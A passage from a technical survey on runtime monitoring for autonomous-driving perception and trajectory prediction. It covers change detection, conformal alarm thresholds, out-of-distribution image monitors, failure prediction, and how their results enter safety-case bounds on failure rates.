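where the offset ζ makes the total drift downward in familiar traffic. An alarm follows when the total exceeds b. Guo and Su give two bounds:

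average delay ≤ mb / (√d − √a)² + m√d / (√d − √a)

average time to a false alarm ≥ m · exp(qb)

In these bounds, d is the true MMD between familiar and unfamiliar pairs minus ζ, a is a noise term that shrinks as the blocks get longer, and q is a positive constant. The delay bound holds for the worst possible timing of the change. As b rises, the delay grows at most in proportion to it, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so accepting a modest extra delay can greatly reduce false alarms.

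The bounds rest on assumptions that a safety case would have to defend. Familiar errors must follow the hidden Markov model, and ζ must be smaller than the true MMD, which is unknown before the change. The proof also treats the distribution of familiar pairs as exact, although engineers must estimate it from limited data. The delay bound is meaningful only if d exceeds a. With blocks of 50, a is at least 0.20, so with Guo and Su's ζ of 0.05 the true MMD must be above 0.25. A subtler change may go undetected for longer than the bound suggests.

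The monitor was tested on recorded tracks shifted by about half a metre on average and never more than one metre. The shifts raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89 metres.

| Recordings | AUROC, mode-aware CUSUM | AUROC, 2026 version | False positives when detecting 95% of changes, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorway) | 0.88 | 0.93 | 24% |
| nuScenes (mixed urban) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 31% |
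| ApolloScape (dense urban) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 39% |

They report delays 15 to 35% shorter than those of the best earlier method at similar false-alarm levels. In one comparison, the delay was 17.5 steps against 26.9 for the mode-aware version. Such short delays are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which makes a decision only after each block of 50 errors, although they also mention a sliding-window update. When the distribution after the change was unknown, an older CUSUM variant that assumes a minimum increase in error was just as fast, with a delay of 16.4 steps against 16.7.

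The shifted tracks stand in for real hazards such as snow or sensor faults. An engineer can use these results to choose a monitor, but would need recordings of real changes to estimate the delay on the road.

### Alarms with a guaranteed detection rate

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold so that the monitor detects at least a chosen share of dangerous cases. Statisticians call this share coverage, but it does not measure how much of the operating domain the data represent. The method works with any score, however crude, and any distribution of scores.

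Suppose an engineer has a model that estimates the probability that a trajectory is unsafe, and 99 examples of unsafe trajectories that were not used to train it. Each example's score is one minus this probability, so a high score means the model gave an unsafe trajectory a low probability of being unsafe. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. The monitor then raises an alarm for any trajectory whose score is at or below the threshold. If the next unsafe trajectory comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of an alarm is at least 90%. In general, for n examples and an accepted miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

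The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the examples would be just as likely in any other order. Independent samples from the same traffic satisfy this condition, but neighbouring video frames do not, and neither do calibration examples from Germany followed by test cases from California. The guarantee is also an average over all the unsafe cases the monitor may meet, so a monitor could detect every danger in daylight, miss most dangers at night, and still satisfy the guarantee if its overall detection rate is high enough.

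### Calibrating locally in an embedding space

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a monitor designed to even out the detection rate between scenes. The monitor checks a path before the car drives it. A vision-language model receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and judges whether the path is safe. The models' own answers were unusable. Of the two models tested, Qwen3-VL recognised only 4.6% of the paths that led to a collision, and Cosmos-Reason2 recognised 39.1%.

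The monitor improves on these answers in several steps:

1. A simple classifier reads the model's embedding and estimates the probability that the path is unsafe. It replaces the model's own answer.
2. UMAP reduces the embedding to two numbers, which serve as a map of driving scenes.
3. For each new scene, the monitor computes a threshold from past examples, giving more weight to those nearby on the map. It does this separately for safe and unsafe examples.
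4. A second set of held-out examples supplies a correction for each of the two labels, which restores the guarantee as long as examples with the same label are exchangeable.

The separate thresholds are necessary because safe examples are far more common. With a shared threshold, the monitor could reach 90% overall by doing well on safe paths while missing many unsafe ones.

Marques and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator, on scenarios that were not in the calibration data. They counted a path as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision, and they aimed to detect 90% of unsafe paths. The table also shows the results with each part of the monitor removed in turn.

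| Monitor | Unsafe paths detected, Qwen | Unsafe paths detected, Cosmos | False alarms on safe paths, Qwen | False alarms on safe paths, Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.6% | 88.4% | 51.8% | 44.5% |
| Without local weighting | 77.5% | 80.5% | 27.7% | 30.4% |
| Without separate corrections for each label | 70.9% | 66.7% | 15.4% | 11.9% |
| Without UMAP (full embedding) | 84.3% | 82.4% | 41.6% | 37.9% |
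| Without the classifier | 99.2% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.0% |

The version without local weighting keeps a separate threshold for each label, so it should have detected at least 90% of the unsafe examples if they had been exchangeable. It detected about 80%, which shows how far detection can fall below the guaranteed rate when the scenarios change. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that the new scenarios and the correlation between video frames both break exchangeability. The theory therefore does not guarantee that the complete monitor's detection rate of nearly 90% on these scenarios will hold on others.

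It is also unclear how much the embedding map contributed. Every version that detected fewer unsafe paths also raised fewer false alarms, as any monitor does when its threshold is less cautious. Showing that local weighting helps would require adjusting the threshold of the version without it until that version also detected 89.6% of unsafe paths, then comparing false alarms. Marques and colleagues do not report this comparison.

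With Qwen, the complete monitor raised about 2,230 correct alarms and 6,650 false ones, so three in four were false. About one in six test frames contained an unsafe path. Unsafe paths are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so nearly all the alarms there would be false unless the monitor became far more selective.

An engineer could also use conformal prediction to set the limit r for the lane-change predictor. They would collect 99 wrong outputs from held-out recordings, one per manoeuvre, measure each output's distance to a cluster centre, and set r to the tenth-smallest. Rejecting every output at or beyond r would flag at least 90% of future errors in similar traffic, whereas the check for matching classes flagged only about 21% of the GRU's errors. But some errors lie close to a centre, so r might have to be so small that the monitor would also reject most of the correct outputs. The engineer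 could check this by applying r to the correct outputs in the same recordings. They would have to repeat the calibration with Californian errors before using the monitor in California.

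## Detecting unfamiliar camera images

A monitor on the lane-change predictor can't make up for objects that the camera network missed, so the perception component needs its own monitor. This monitor could compare each new camera image with the training images and warn the rest of the car when the new one looks unfamiliar.

### Building an image monitor

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, build such a monitor in four steps:

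1. Run the perception component's training images through a foundation-model encoder and store their embeddings.
2. Fit a model of the embeddings' density, which shows where in the embedding space training images are common and where they are rare.
3. Choose a threshold t.
4. While driving, embed each new image, compute its score c from the density model, and flag the image unless c is above t.

The monitor needs no access to the inner layers of the perception network, which a supplier may keep secret.

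The density model in step 2 can be simple or elaborate. Let z be the embedding of the new image and z₁ to zₙ those of the training images. Mean cosine similarity compares z with the average training embedding z̄:

c(z) = z·z̄ / (‖z‖ ‖z̄‖)

If the training embeddings all have length one, similarity to their mean, z̄, ranks new images in the same order as average similarity to every training image, but requires only one comparison per new image. This method works poorly when the training images form separate groups, such as tunnels and open squares, because z̄ may lie between the groups, where there are no training images.

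A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training embeddings. A function φ maps them into a space with more dimensions. The algorithm then looks for a flat boundary with nearly all of them on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. It minimises

½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(zᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w and ρ set the direction and offset of the boundary, and ξᵢ is the amount by which training image i falls on the wrong side. The constant ν, between 0 and 1, controls how many training images can. The score is c(z) = w·φ(z) − ρ, which is negative outside the boundary.

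A Gaussian mixture describes the embeddings as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Sₖ:

c(z) = log Σₖ πₖ N(z | μₖ, Sₖ)

With a single cloud, this is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Keser and colleagues choose the number of clouds that minimises the Akaike information criterion, 2m − 2 ln L, where m is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data. With an embedding of 768 numbers, each cloud has 295,296 distinct covariance entries, so a few thousand training images give only rough estimates of them.

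A normalising flow is a network that learns an invertible function g, which turns the training embeddings into a single standard Gaussian cloud. The score is

c(z) = log N(g(z) | 0, I) + log |det J(z)|

where J is the matrix of g's derivatives. The second term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. In one dimension, if the embeddings are Gaussian with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, then g(z) = (z − 10)/2 and the correction is log ½. To handle more complicated shapes, g consists of several layers. Each layer splits its input into halves u and v, leaves u unchanged, and rescales and shifts v by amounts that depend on u:

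u′ = u, v′ = v ⊙ exp(s(u)) + h(u)

Here s and h are small networks, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This layer is easy to invert, and its correction is the sum of the values in s(u).

For step 3, Keser and colleagues use a few familiar and a few unfamiliar images to set the threshold t. They call their method unsupervised, but only the density model is. An engineer could set t from held-out familiar images alone, for example so that 95% of them pass, but this fixes the false-alarm rate and leaves the detection rate unknown. Using unfamiliar images as well gives an estimate of the detection rate, but only for the kinds of image in the sample, so a threshold that catches thick fog may miss thin fog.

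### Measuring detection

The AUROC compares the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images without fixing a threshold, while the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is measured at one threshold. Keser and colleagues count familiar images as the positives, so they set the threshold t to accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor also accepts. Other researchers count unfamiliar images as the positives, which makes FPR95 a false-alarm rate, so a safety case has to state which definition it uses.

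Suppose a monitor scores 20 familiar images and four unfamiliar ones. Two familiar images score 2 and 5, and the other 18 score at least 8. The unfamiliar images score 1, 3, 4 and 7. Of the 80 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the unfamiliar image has the lower score in 20 + 19 + 19 + 18 = 76, so the AUROC is 0.95. The highest threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images lies just below 5. The unfamiliar image with a score of 7 also passes, so FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at this threshold, is 25% despite the high AUROC.

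The monitor also rejects 5% of familiar images at this threshold. For a camera recording 16 images a second, this is about 2,900 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving.

### The benchmark on street scenes

Keser and colleagues used street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection from German cities, as the familiar images. They tested 19 versions of four encoders:

- CLIP, trained on images with captions;
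- DINO and DINOv2, trained on images without labels;
- Grounding DINO, trained to find objects from a text description.

They combined each encoder with five density models, the four above and average similarity to every training image. The unfamiliar images came from several collections. Lost and Found shows real objects on the road, such as cargo, in surroundings like those of Cityscapes. Other sets add artificial objects, fog, lens flare or raindrops to Cityscapes images. ACDC contains images taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night, and the tests with it used its own clear-weather images as the familiar ones. The Indian Driving Dataset differs from Cityscapes in both objects and surroundings.

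The table gives FPR95 for one strong version of each encoder, always with a normalising flow.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road | 16% | 37% | 59% | 46% |
| Artificial objects | 2% | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Thin artificial fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Thick artificial fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
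| Artificial raindrops | 0% | 4% | 0% | 35% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |
| Indian streets | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Grounding DINO with a flow was the best combination overall, and it accepted no more than 8% of the real fog and night images. Its result on real rain was weak, possibly because the artificial set shows drops on the lens, whereas the ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. A DINO encoder with an older network design gave some of the worst results. Combined with a Gaussian mixture, it accepted 94% of the images with artificial objects. With a support vector machine, its AUROC on the same images was 0.50, the same as guessing.

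The density model mattered as much as the encoder. The same version of Grounding DINO accepted 2% of the images with artificial objects when used with a flow, but 82% when used with mean cosine similarity. For CLIP on real objects, a Gaussian mixture did better than a flow, accepting 23% of the images rather than 37%. Because results vary this much, the highest score among the 95 combinations on a given test set is probably a little optimistic due to luck, and an engineer would need fresh images to measure that combination's real performance.

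Broad pre-training helped mainly with detecting artificial objects. When Keser and colleagues replaced Grounding DINO's encoder with a network of the same design trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, FPR95 rose from 2% to 53% for artificial objects but was still only 5% for raindrops. GradNorm, an older method that uses gradients inside the perception network, accepted as familiar 6% of the thick-fog images and almost none of those with raindrops, but 94% of those with artificial objects.

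In some of these tests, the monitor may be responding to something other than the unfamiliar object. The Lost and Found images come from different recordings than the Cityscapes images, so a monitor could tell the two apart by differences in camera or processing, without detecting the object on the road. The artificial objects may also contain traces of the image generator. A simple control would be to test the monitor on Lost and Found recordings of an empty road, and on Cityscapes images in which the generator had redrawn a patch of plain tarmac.

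Keser and colleagues then checked whether unfamiliar images cause more errors. They trained three segmentation networks on Cityscapes and ran them on images of Indian streets. These networks label every pixel as road, car and so on. They ranked the Indian images by density score and kept only the most familiar ones. The table shows the mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes.

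| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Filtering improved segmentation, so the score carries some information about a network's errors even though the monitor uses no information about that network. But discarding three-quarters of the images gained only four to six percentage points. The test also did not use the alarm threshold, which accepts 95% of Cityscapes images. At that threshold, the monitor would reject almost every Indian image, so the car could not drive in India at all.

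### Why a small pedestrian can disappear

Weather changes the whole image, while an object changes only a small part of it. Many whole-image embeddings are averages. The network divides the image into N cells, computes a vector for each, and takes the mean. If a pedestrian changes m of the cells by an amount Δ, the embedding moves by

(m/N) · Δ

If the embedding is a plain average over a grid of 40 × 12 cells, a distant pedestrian who changes two cells by Δ moves it by Δ/240. Thick fog that changes every cell by Δ moves it 240 times as far. Ordinary differences between streets also move the embedding and can easily hide the pedestrian's effect. Some encoders use a learned weighting instead of a plain average, but nothing guarantees a high weight for the pedestrian. Grounding DINO may have done better on objects because Keser and colleagues joined the outputs of its last three layers, which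 represent the image at different scales.

An engineer could instead score every pixel or region separately. Keser and colleagues decided against scoring pixels because it produces too many false alarms. With only 50 regions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of ordinary images would have at least one false alarm.

A more basic problem is that measures of unfamiliarity cannot reveal a detector's errors on familiar images. A density monitor should accept an image of a person in ordinary clothes on an ordinary pavement, even if the detector misses that person, perhaps because a parked car hides their legs.

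### Predicting missed objects from the detector's own layers

Two groups have trained monitors to predict the detector's errors directly. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, mark each image in which it misses an object, and train a second network to recognise such images from the detector's inner layers.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested this on driving images. They took features from four layers of the detector, averaged each layer over the image, and trained a small attention network to weigh the layers and predict whether the detector had missed any vehicle or person. They trained this monitor on images the detector had not seen in training. This matters because a detector usually misses fewer objects in its own training images than in new ones. The table compares their method with a monitor that uses only the last layer and one that uses only the detector's confidence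 scores. An "error frame" is an image with at least one missed object.

| Images and detector | AUROC, four layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, confidence | Error frames missed, four layers | Error frames missed, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 21% | 6% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.798 | 13% | 33% |
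| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 3% | 4% |

Using four layers always gave the highest AUROC, but on KITTI with DETR it missed more than three times as many error frames as using the last layer alone. Keser and Knoll attribute this to the uneven mix of error and error-free frames. A different threshold might have reversed the ranking, so an engineer should compare such monitors at the same false-alarm rate. The 3% in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the published scores imply that about three in ten of the flagged frames contained no missed object. On BDD100K, the larger and more varied collection, the detector's confidence scores had almost as high an AUROC as its inner layers. The method also averages each layer over the image, which dilutes the signal from small objects.

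*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) adds an outside encoder, DINO. A network takes features from three scales of the YOLOv8 detector and a DINO embedding of the whole image, and produces two 64-number vectors, one for the detector and one for DINO. The network is trained to make the vectors point the same way when YOLOv8 has found every person and in different directions when it has missed someone. The cosine similarity of the vectors is the safety score. Two unrelated vectors of this length are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a meaningless input should by default score near zero and produce a warning.

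They tested the monitor on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The AUROC for predicting a missed person was 0.929. Measures of unfamiliarity computed from the same detector had an AUROC of at most 0.543, hardly better than guessing.

The improvement comes more from the error labels than from the comparison of angles. Replacing the cosine similarity with an ordinary classifier lowered the 84.5% only to 83.7%. Part of the improvement may come from rejecting crowds. An image counts as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses one person, so photographs of many people are nearly always unsafe. A monitor that only recognised crowds would increase the detection rate on the remaining images, but in a car it would set off alarms on every busy street. A comparison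 with a monitor based only on the number of detected people would show how much of the improvement comes from rejecting crowds.

The monitor also helped much less with unfamiliar images. For six other styles, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. In bad weather, the style most relevant to driving, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. These results contradict Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that their method achieves 85% on new visual domains too.

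### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. Let f(x) be a network's answer to input x and Ω(x) the correct answer. The set of inputs on which the network is right is its model scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A safety monitor should reject inputs outside D_f, but unfamiliarity is only a proxy for this. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs raises needless alarms when the network handles them correctly, and it misses the network's failures on familiar inputs.

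Unfamiliarity is also hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The errors can be counted using the labels, but there is no clear step at which the images became out-of-distribution.

They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using the known origin of each image. They tested it on two network designs and 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images, including new classes, altered images and images designed to fool the network. Even when all the unfamiliar images showed new classes, which the network can't classify correctly, the perfect detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors in the median experiment. It did worse on altered and deceptive images.

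The result could be much worse on the road because unfamiliar images are rare there. Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on half of those and on 2% of the familiar ones. Its errors then make up 0.5% + 1.98% = 2.48% of all images, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only a fifth of those errors.

Guérin and colleagues also found that the ranking of six real monitors changed when they measured the detection of errors instead of unfamiliar images. Their remedy is easy to apply because most existing monitors work for either purpose and only need to be tested against errors. They also recommend fitting the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong. For a monitor that draws boxes around the training embeddings, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with hardly any extra false alarms.

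Li and colleagues criticise the same methods for nearly the opposite reason. They accept that the goal is to recognise inputs from a different distribution, but argue that a classifier's features and confidence can't achieve it. A network has low confidence when it can't decide between known classes, which also happens with ambiguous familiar images, and it may classify an unfamiliar image confidently. Feature collapse is one problem with distance in the embedding space. Another is that only a few directions separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and the rest add noise. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse for others.

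The street-scene benchmark partly addresses this. A foundation-model encoder has learned from far more than the familiar classes, so it is less likely to lack the features that reveal a new object. Such an encoder doesn't solve the problem of useless directions, which may be one reason the best encoder for objects was not the best for wet roads. Li and colleagues also argue that larger models and more data don't fix the underlying mismatch, and that density models have their own fundamental limits.

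The filtering test partly counters Guérin and colleagues' argument, since segmentation was better on the more familiar Indian images. The results on missed people support their argument more strongly. Unfamiliarity was almost useless for predicting YOLOv8's misses on ordinary photographs. Its best AUROC rose to 0.689 on the six unusual styles, still below the 0.803 of the monitor trained on errors.

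Hodge and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs still matter, even though such an input need not be dangerous and a system can handle it safely. The safety case assumes a particular operating domain, so it can't guarantee safety outside that domain, even if the network happens to be right. An alarm may therefore be justified even when the network's output was correct, because engineers had no evidence for trusting that output.

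### Combining three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) try to settle the dispute in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* by giving each kind of monitor its own task. An ODD monitor applies rules to data such as position and weather. An OOD monitor examines only the input and compares it with the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's inner layers or outputs. Under this scheme, a density model on a foundation-model encoder is an OOD monitor, but a Mahalanobis distance in the detector's own embedding is an out-of-model-scope monitor, which engineers should judge by the errors it catches.

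The scheme was tested on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The OOD monitor checked four simple properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edge detail. The third monitor checked whether features near the network's output fell inside boxes around the features from correct detections in the training data. The figures in every column except the last are shares of the 2,212 test images, and those in the last column are calculated from the others.

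| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct outputs rejected | Rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. The last column makes this less convincing. The network was wrong on 20% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right 20% of the time. The ODD and OOD monitors barely did better than that, and adding more random monitors would also catch more errors, because more images would be rejected. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out errors.

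On damaged images, by contrast, the OOD monitor caught more errors. With heavy noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of them, probably because the noise also disturbed the features it used. This is a good reason to use both monitors, with a check on the input first. However, in heavy fog the network was still right on 71% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability their monitors achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

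### From alarm to action

Hodge and colleagues warn safety engineers not to treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a level of safety. A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still fail often enough to cause serious hazards, so they recommend redundant monitoring. They also describe a tuning trade-off in which a monitor sensitive enough to notice a subtly different object tends to react to harmless noise, while one that tolerates noise may miss the object, especially if the object shares its shape or texture with something familiar. They note that most research examines how unfamiliar data affect the learned component but not the whole system.

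That effect depends on what the car does after an alarm. Keser and colleagues simply removed the flagged images from their test, which they compare to handing over to a perfectly reliable driver in a perfectly reliable way. In a real car, there are several options:

- Hand control to a human, if one is available and has time to react.
- Slow down or stop, which is safer in a side street than in the fast lane of a motorway.
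- Run a slower, more capable network on the same image.
- Switch to a simpler safety controller. Hodge and colleagues describe a system that works out which states a vehicle could reach in the next moments and switches when a dangerous one is among them.
- Generate or select a fallback plan with a foundation model. Of two systems in the York review, FORTRESS generates plans that reach a safe goal while avoiding known kinds of failure, and AESOP compares the situation with past experience before a language model chooses a response.

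The car's response can depend on the kind of alarm. If the camera image is damaged, the car can rely more on radar and laser scanners. If a monitor predicts that the detector has missed a person, the car should slow down and leave more room. An alarm should never cancel braking for an object that the detector has found, as one did for the road worker in SMIRK.

Frequent false alarms rule out a drastic response to a single image. The car could wait for several flagged images in a row, but this would delay its reaction. Keser and colleagues' best encoder processed about 16 images a second on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels more than four metres while it waits for five images. To avoid some of this delay, the car could slow down slightly after the first alarm and respond more strongly if the alarms continue.

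Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers analyse flagged scenes after the drive to find out why they were unfamiliar, and add them to the training data where appropriate. This means returning to the system specification and updating the ODD and the safety case. If there is still too little data for some condition, the engineers can narrow the ODD to exclude that condition.

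## Turning the checks into a bound on the failure rate

Engineers writing a safety case eventually have to state how often a component will give a wrong output that nothing else in the car catches. Clustering scores, coverage scores and AUROCs are not failure rates, and no single test covers everything a car may meet. Engineers therefore split the failure probability into parts and look for evidence on each.

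### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose that a share u of the inputs on the road is unfamiliar. The monitor misses a share m of these, and the component gets a share w of the missed ones wrong. On familiar inputs, undetected errors occur at a rate e. Then

P(undetected failure) = (1 − u) · e + u · m · w

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the monitor misses 5% of them, and the component misjudges half of the ones it misses. Unfamiliar inputs then cause failures at a rate of 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025, or 2.5 per 10,000 inputs. If the error rate on familiar inputs is 1 in 10,000, unfamiliar inputs cause more than twice as many failures as familiar ones.

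| Case | Failures per 10,000, familiar inputs | Failures per 10,000, unfamiliar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Half the error rate on familiar inputs | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Monitor misses 36% | 1.0 | 18 | 19 |
| No monitor, every unfamiliar input misjudged | 1.0 | 100 | 101 |

The 36% is the share of images with thin artificial fog that Keser and colleagues' best image monitor accepted. The same monitor accepted none of the images with thick fog, so the total could be 1 or 19 depending on how thick the fog is. The formula also assumes that the car responds safely to every alarm.

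*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar split to a network that detects stop signs on public streets in Germany. A failure is a stop sign that the network misses without giving a warning. The target is a failure rate of at most 0.2%, shown with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images of stop signs, this allows fewer than 149 misses, rather than the 200 that 0.2% would give, to leave a margin for chance.

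Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the ODD, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails there. The table gives the highest failure rate the tests may show, including the margin, as the argument accounts for more factors. In the last column, 0.1% of the test labels are wrong, and the calculation assumes that each wrong label hides a failure.

| The argument includes | Allowed failure rate in tests | Allowed rate with label errors |
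|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| and 0.05% of inputs from outside the ODD | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| and a monitor that catches 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| and a location check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The monitor in the third row caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but with so few failures an engineer can claim only 30% at the required confidence. The location check helps because half of the cases outside the ODD are cars that have left Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of those. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the same assumption makes it impossible to show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, however many images the test uses.

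Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to give numerical credit to a monitor that compares new inputs with known ones. Engineers have a representative sample from inside the ODD but none from outside, so they can measure the monitor's false-alarm rate but not its detection rate. Giving an embedding monitor no credit means setting m to 1 in the formula. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using such monitors as a last line of defence. Engineers can give credit to a monitor that looks for the component's own errors, because test sets contain such errors. De Candido's check for matching classes flagged about 21% of the GRU's errors, so in similar traffic it would lower e by roughly that share.

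The safety case must also define the boundary between the two parts. Kläs and colleagues put it at the edge of the ODD, while with an embedding monitor it is at the edge of the training data. A rare but valid German stop sign may be inside the ODD but outside the training data. Errors on such signs belong in e if the test images represent the whole ODD, and in the unfamiliar part otherwise. Without a fixed boundary, engineers may count these errors twice or not at all.

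### How many error-free samples a bound needs

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after an error-free test, which is close to 3/n.

De Candido's test set had 4,371 windows. With no errors on that many independent samples, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 0.07%, or 7 in 10,000. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent samples without an error. The most accurate network, the GRU, got about 329 windows wrong, so the upper bound on its error rate is about 8.2%.

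The windows are not independent, because up to three come from the same manoeuvre. A common correction divides n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of windows per manoeuvre and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the three windows always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and the test set is equivalent to only 1,457 independent samples, which raises the bound for a perfect score to 0.2%. No correction for sample size can account for the possible leak between training and test data.

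A bound on the average failure rate is also weak evidence about the most dangerous class. With seven balanced classes, there are only about 624 windows in which a left change is imminent. Even if the component recognised all of them, the bound on the share missed would still be 0.48%.

The same reasoning applies to road tests. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, take the required distance without a single hazardous event from ISO 21448:

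distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate of events, and α is the accepted chance of passing a system with a higher rate. For one event per million kilometres and an α of 5%, the distance is about three million kilometres. The example in the standard uses a confidence of only 67%, and raising this to 99% makes the distance more than four times as long.

If an event occurs before the end, the system has failed the test. Engineers can't extend the test to make up for it, because each extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. They can allow for one event from the start, but the required distance then grows to about 4.7 million kilometres.

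### From frames to hours

Hazard targets are usually rates per hour or per kilometre, while engineers test perception networks frame by frame. At 25 frames a second, an hour contains 90,000 frames, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means nine wrong frames an hour. Their danger depends on whether they occur close together.

Let p be the share of wrong frames, F the number of frames in an hour, and L the average length of a run of wrong frames. If a run is equally likely to end at any frame, the number of runs per hour that last at least k frames is

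(F · p / L) · (1 − 1/L)ᵏ⁻¹

If errors were independent, a run of 12 wrong frames, or about half a second, would practically never happen. If the same frame error rate came from runs averaging 50 frames, a run would start every five and a half hours, and about four in five would last half a second or more.

Simulations support counting runs of consecutive failures. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. The share of trials without a collision stopped improving once the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, and the length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a simulated motorway. When it reappeared,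 the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the trials ended in a collision.

Many other errors are harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with speed and distance errors that make a dangerous situation look safe, because both can lead to a collision. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their criticality thresholds. They offer the scores as a way to sort errors, not as a replacement for tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

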